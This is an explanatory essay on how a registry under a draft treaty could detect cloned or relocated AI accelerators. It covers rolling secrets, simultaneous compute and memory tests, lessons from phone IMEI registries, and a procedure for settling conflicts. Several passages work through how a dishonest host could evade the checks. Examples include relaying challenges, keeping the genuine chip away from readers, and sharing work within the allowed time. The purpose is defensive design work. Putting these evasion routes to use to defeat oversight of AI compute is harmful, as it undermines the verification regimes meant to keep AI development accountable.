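Suppose a chip answers from within 500 kilometres of Singapore and, three hours later, from within 500 kilometres of Frankfurt, about 10,000 kilometres away. It would have had to travel at least 9,000 kilometres, at 3,000 kilometres an hour. An airliner flies at about 900, so the two answers conflict. But if the two sites are 20 kilometres apart and each location is uncertain by 32 kilometres, the combined uncertainty is greater than the distance, so answers from the two sites will never conflict.

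A treaty could set a stricter test than whether an aircraft could have carried the chip between its reported locations in time. Technicians need hours to remove, pack and reinstall an accelerator, and the draft treaty requires 14 days' notice of any move. Under that rule, if an entry's reported location changed to another city without notice, the change would need an explanation even if the chip had time to travel there.

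The same reasoning applies to a chip's route from the factory to its owner. *Securing RFID systems by detecting tag cloning* (Lehtonen, Ostojic and colleagues, 2009) describes systems that learn which movements between sites are normal and flag the others. RFID tags are small radio labels that shops and warehouses use to track goods. Zanetti, Capkun and Juels point out that real supply chains often have "blind zones" where nobody reads the tags and a forger can introduce goods with cloned ones. An accelerator that passes through ten companies has a similar blind zone wherever a company doesn't record its arrival.

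A host can relay challenges from two cities to one genuine chip, which will then appear to be in both, so a location conflict doesn't prove that two devices exist. To tell a relay from a copy, the registry needs information that changes in one device but not in the other.

### A secret that changes at every contact

Lehtonen and colleagues studied a cheap way to detect cloned RFID tags when the tags can't perform cryptography. Each tag stores a random number as well as its permanent identifier. When a reader scans the tag, a central computer checks the random number against its own record and has the reader write a new one. After someone clones a tag, the next scan updates only the original or the clone, and the other keeps an old number that no longer matches the record.

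An accelerator registry could add a changing secret to its usual signature check. Suppose the host copies chip 417's key and current secret, 5821, into a cheap computer. The host then moves the chip elsewhere and brings it back for an inspection in May.

| Contact | Device that answers | Secret it gives | Secret the registry expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, remote | Clone | 5821 | 5821 | Accepted, and the new secret is 0394 |
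| April, remote | Clone | 0394 | 0394 | Accepted, and the new secret is 7716 |
| May, inspection | Genuine chip | 5821 | 7716 | Alarm |

In this case the genuine chip triggers the alert. The registry's records show that a second device has answered under entry 417, but not which of the two is the copy, so someone has to examine both. The records also show roughly when the copying happened, because the genuine chip still has the secret it received at its last contact.

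The clone would have failed at its first contact if the genuine chip had answered before it in March. If the genuine chip never answered again, there would be no alarm.

How often the method works therefore depends on how often the original returns. Lehtonen and colleagues estimated this from the records of a building with electronic door cards. A cloned card would have failed immediately if the real card had updated its number since the copying. The chance of this was 41 per cent after two hours and 72 per cent after a day. In the records, 99.15 per cent of scans were followed by another scan of the same card, so the method would eventually have detected nearly every clone. An earlier system that looked for unusual patterns of movement in the same records caught 76 per cent of simulated clones and wrongly flagged 8 per cent of genuine uses. If 1 per cent of scans came from clones, that system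 would raise more than ten false alarms for each clone it caught.

The 99.15 per cent figure describes cardholders who kept using their cards, unaware that someone had copied them. A cheating host, by contrast, controls both the original and the copy, and can keep the original away from every reader. Zanetti, Capkun and Juels's blind zones cause the same problem, but here the host creates the blind zone deliberately.

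The host might also try to update the accelerator before the inspection by loading the clone's latest secret into it. A designer can prevent this by having the chip's root of trust generate part of each new secret itself and accept no substitute from outside. The host would then have to use the genuine chip for every contact and copy its secrets again each time. At TEE.fail's speed, the copying would occupy one set of equipment for about three weeks of every month. If each attempt destroyed one chip in a hundred, a year of this would destroy about 11 per cent of the chips.

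The changing secret also helps identify the cause of a location conflict. If answers from two cities follow a single sequence of changes to the secret, one chip is probably giving both through a relay. If the sequences diverge, a second device has the key.

### Giving every chip work at the same time

A copied identity can answer a challenge, but it adds no computing power. An inspector can therefore test for copies by giving every registered chip a demanding job at the same time. In the running example, 8,000 accelerators would have to do the work of 10,000, which would take 10,000 / 8,000 = 1.25 times as long.

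The inspector has to disconnect the declared site from outside networks before the test. Otherwise the 2,000 accelerators at the secret site can do their share of the work remotely, and the host can pass on time. The host would only have to pause its secret work during the test, and an hour-long test every week would take up just 0.6 per cent of the hidden chips' time. Scher and Thiergart describe a more demanding approach, in which a data centre continuously records what its chips do and shows that too few chip-hours are left unexplained for a forbidden training run.

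#### Tying the work to each key

The job could be the 1,000 matrix multiplications that would expose a slow chip. The inspector sends a different random number to each entry, the chip generates its matrices from that number, and the entry's key signs the results to show which entry took part. If every chip received the same job, the host could do it once and have all 10,000 keys sign the answer.

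Separate jobs prevent the host from reusing an answer, but it can still divide the work among its accelerators. A cheap computer with a copied key can sign any result, including one from an accelerator in the next rack. The 8,000 accelerators can complete all 10 million multiplications by doing 1,250 each, then pass the extra results to the cheap computers for signing. The inspector can then detect the sharing only from the total time.

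The deadline is therefore critical, because if the inspector allows a fraction *s* more than the normal time, the host can be missing up to *s* / (1 + *s*) of its chips and still finish on time.

| Extra time allowed | Missing chips that could go unnoticed, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 476 |
| 10% | 909 |
| 25% | 2,000 |
| 50% | 3,333 |

A 30-second limit is enough to tell an H100 from an older chip, but it may be too long here. If the multiplications normally take an H100 24 seconds, 8,000 of them can finish the work of 10,000 in 30 seconds. The host may also make its chips a few per cent faster by cooling them better or raising their clock speed. The inspector should therefore measure the normal time on a few chips from the same site, after testing them in isolation.

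#### Filling the memory

The inspector can run a sharper test by loading 80 gigabytes of random data for each entry. Ten thousand entries for H100s would require 800 terabytes, but 8,000 H100s have only 640 terabytes of memory. The host could keep the other 160 terabytes in the servers' ordinary memory, which is easily large enough, often 2 terabytes per server. Each accelerator would then need about 0.3 seconds to fetch its extra 20 gigabytes, more than ten times as long as it takes to read its own memory, so requiring a response within a tenth of a second would expose the shortage.

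Loading the data is the difficult part. Sending 800 terabytes over a single 100-gigabit line would take almost 18 hours. The inspector would need to use many lines or bring the data on drives. Nobody appears to have tried such a test on thousands of accelerators.

#### Hardware that makes up the shortfall

The host can also pass by doing the missing chips' work on other hardware. At peak speeds, replacing 2,000 H100s in the matrix test would take about 6,300 A100s or 13,400 H20s. Unregistered H100s could replace them one for one, but a host with 2,000 of those would have had no need to move registered ones.

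Borrowed hardware is a bigger concern because the host needs it only during the test. It could rent accelerators for a day, or use the same ones at two declared sites in the same week. Short notice, a freeze on moving hardware, and testing all of the host's sites at once make this harder. Even then, a pass shows only that the site has enough computing power for its entries. To learn whether the registered chips are supplying it, the inspector still has to examine some of them individually.

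### What phone registries have found

Mobile phone networks have dealt with duplicate identities for years. Every phone has an International Mobile Equipment Identity (IMEI), a 15-digit number that usually consists of eight digits for the model, six for the individual phone and one check digit. The phone sends its IMEI when it connects, and the network can refuse service if the number is on a blocklist. Manufacturers are supposed to make the number permanent, but ITU's *Reliability of International Mobile station Equipment Identity (IMEI)* (2020) describes repair tools that can rewrite it on some phones. Thieves use these tools to get blocked phones working again, and makers of counterfeits often give their phones a genuine model's number.

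Some IMEIs are shared by thousands of phones. Udayavani's *Over 13,000 mobile phones found running on same IMEI, manufacturer booked* (2020) reports that police in the Indian city of Meerut found one IMEI on about 13,500 phones. They discovered it only because an officer's phone still didn't work properly after a repair. Police in Jabalpur have spoken of about 100,000 devices on a single IMEI, according to Lokmat Times. In Pakistan, Daily Times' *PTA blocks over 175,000 illegal IMEI devices* (2021) reports 880,780 duplicated IMEIs linked to 5.28 million phone numbers, about six per IMEI.

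The largest figure comes from Bangladesh, which opened a national register on 1 January 2026. DigiBangla Tech's *NEIR Unmasks Massive Clone Phone Menace in Bangladesh* (2026) reports that ten years of records contained 39.1 million devices with an IMEI of fourteen nines, which is plainly a placeholder. Some of the duplicates may belong to security cameras and other connected devices, which the networks can't distinguish from phones.

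#### Honest owners of copied numbers

If a network blocks a duplicated IMEI, it also cuts off the phone that had the number first. ITU warns that genuine owners may complain or go to court. Governments have dealt with this in different ways:

- India blocks a phone that its owner reports stolen, but puts other phones already using the same number on an override list so that they keep working. The manual for CEIR, the national register, explains that a great many cloned phones are in use.
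- Bangladesh said it would mark suspect phones as "grey" and not switch them off. On the day the register opened, protesters vandalised the regulator's building.
- Colombia never removes a duplicated number from its blocklist, but a phone can keep working if its user shows that nobody has altered it, according to the communications regulator, CRC (2026).

Pakistan's procedure is the most detailed. Under *DIRBS SOP 2017*, the rules of the country's telecommunications authority (PTA), the owner of a phone with a duplicated identity number receives a text message and has 15 days to send proof such as the invoice, the warranty card and photographs of the phone and its box. Officials compare these with network records, including when each SIM card used the number and on which generation of network, and can ask to see the phone. They then block the number except when it is used with the SIM card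 of the genuine phone's owner. Duplicates already in use by mid-January 2019 could keep working for as long as the phones lasted.

India, Bangladesh and Pakistan all left existing clones in service because there were too many to remove. An accelerator registry could avoid this by checking for duplicates from the first day of enrolment.

#### Whether cloning fell

Colombia has the best evidence of a decline in duplicate IMEIs. In 2016 about 13 per cent of its IMEIs appeared with three or more phone numbers within 30 days, which suggests cloning, though some of these phones may belong to people with several SIM cards. The country began controlling duplicates in 2017, and ITU reports a sharp fall afterwards. CRC (2022) says networks blocked 828,604 phones for duplicate IMEIs in 2017, 601,920 in 2018, 422,357 in 2019 and 69,892 in 2020. It repeats the 2020 figure for 2021, so at least one of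 the two may be a copying error.

These are counts of blocked phones, not of clones in use. They would fall if cloning became less common, if the networks had already blocked most old clones, or if the networks had started looking less hard. Colombia's controls probably reduced the number of detectable duplicates, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

Pakistan's published totals don't settle the matter either, because they cover more than cloning and appear to be running totals, which can only rise. CW Pakistan (2025) reports that they rose from about 26 million blocked fake or replica phones in October 2021 to more than 55 million in July 2025. ITU (2026) still describes copied IMEIs as a growing problem worldwide.

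Fewer duplicates would not necessarily mean less crime. Karisma (2020), a study by a Colombian digital-rights group, found no clear rise or fall in phone theft after registration began. The regulator later agreed that registration had no lasting effect on theft.

#### Where the comparison fails

Much of the trouble with IMEIs comes from weaknesses that an accelerator registry can avoid. There are billions of phones, many of them cheap, and their makers have little reason to spend money on protecting the IMEI. An IMEI is also only an identifier, so any phone can report another phone's. ITU suggests that networks ask phones to sign a fresh random number with a key installed at the factory, but nobody had done this by 2020. Recent Nvidia accelerators can already sign a number this way. They also cost enough to justify in-person inspection, and they have far fewer owners than phones do.

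Cloned phones are also easier to detect than cloned accelerators. A phone is of little use without a network, so the clone and the original both report their identity number almost every day, and their owners are usually strangers who can't coordinate. An accelerator can work for years without contacting a registry, and one host may control both copies. The ITU acknowledges that even a cloned phone is very hard to identify if its number belongs to the same model and isn't in use elsewhere. A host can create the same situation with a cloned accelerator by keeping the genuine one from contacting the registry.

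### False alarms

Even a small error rate will produce many conflicts in a large registry. If 10 million chips each make contact once a day and one contact in 100,000 goes wrong, the registry will receive 100 false alarms a day. Several ordinary events could cause them:

- A workshop moves a package to another board, so one board number appears with two different chips.
- A server records local time as universal time. In Singapore this puts an answer eight hours out, enough to make an ordinary delivery look impossible.
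- A clerk swaps two digits, or types a row of nines because the real number isn't available.
- A connection fails after the registry has issued a new secret but before the chip has stored it.

The registry can prevent many false alarms. A check digit like the IMEI's catches any single wrong digit and most swaps of adjacent digits, and software can reject placeholders and numbers that are already enrolled. Landmarks can use a common clock so that their timestamps agree. If a connection fails while a chip's secret is being replaced, the registry can accept the old secret until the chip confirms that it has the new one.

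Automatic penalties would be a mistake, since honest owners also break administrative rules. Colombia's telecom regulator, the CRC, found that networks there blocked more phones for being unregistered than for being reported stolen.

### Settling a conflict

When a conflict remains after these corrections, the inspector could settle it as follows:

1. The inspector sends fresh challenges to both locations at the same moment. This rules out an old clerical error and shows whether both devices are still answering.
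2. The registry freezes the entry, and if the two units have separate entries, it freezes both. The host can't sell, scrap or exchange either unit, but can keep using them for declared work until the inspector arrives.
3. The inspector seals both units where they are and has them taken to a neutral laboratory.
4. The laboratory tests each unit in isolation. It compares the unit's key, its fuse identifiers and its physical fingerprint with those recorded at enrolment.
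5. The registry corrects the entries, and the maker revokes any key that has been in two devices. The genuine chip receives a new key while the inspector watches.

| What the laboratory finds | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same key in both units, but only one has the right fuse identifiers and fingerprint | Someone copied the key into the other unit |
| Same key in two genuine chips, each with its own enrolled fuse identifiers | The factory gave two chips one key |
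| Different keys and fuse identifiers, but the same label | Someone moved or copied a label, or made a clerical error |
| One unit matches in every respect and the other has no key of its own | The second unit was relaying challenges to the first |

The fingerprint matters most when the fuse identifiers also agree, since a device with a copied key can report copied fuse identifiers too.

A dishonest host may produce only one unit and say that the other never existed. It could blame the second location on a network fault, which a relay closely resembles. Two signed answers containing different secrets would be harder to explain, because a network fault can't create a valid signature. If the inspector has two such answers, they should treat the missing unit as an undeclared device and keep the entry frozen until the host accounts for it.
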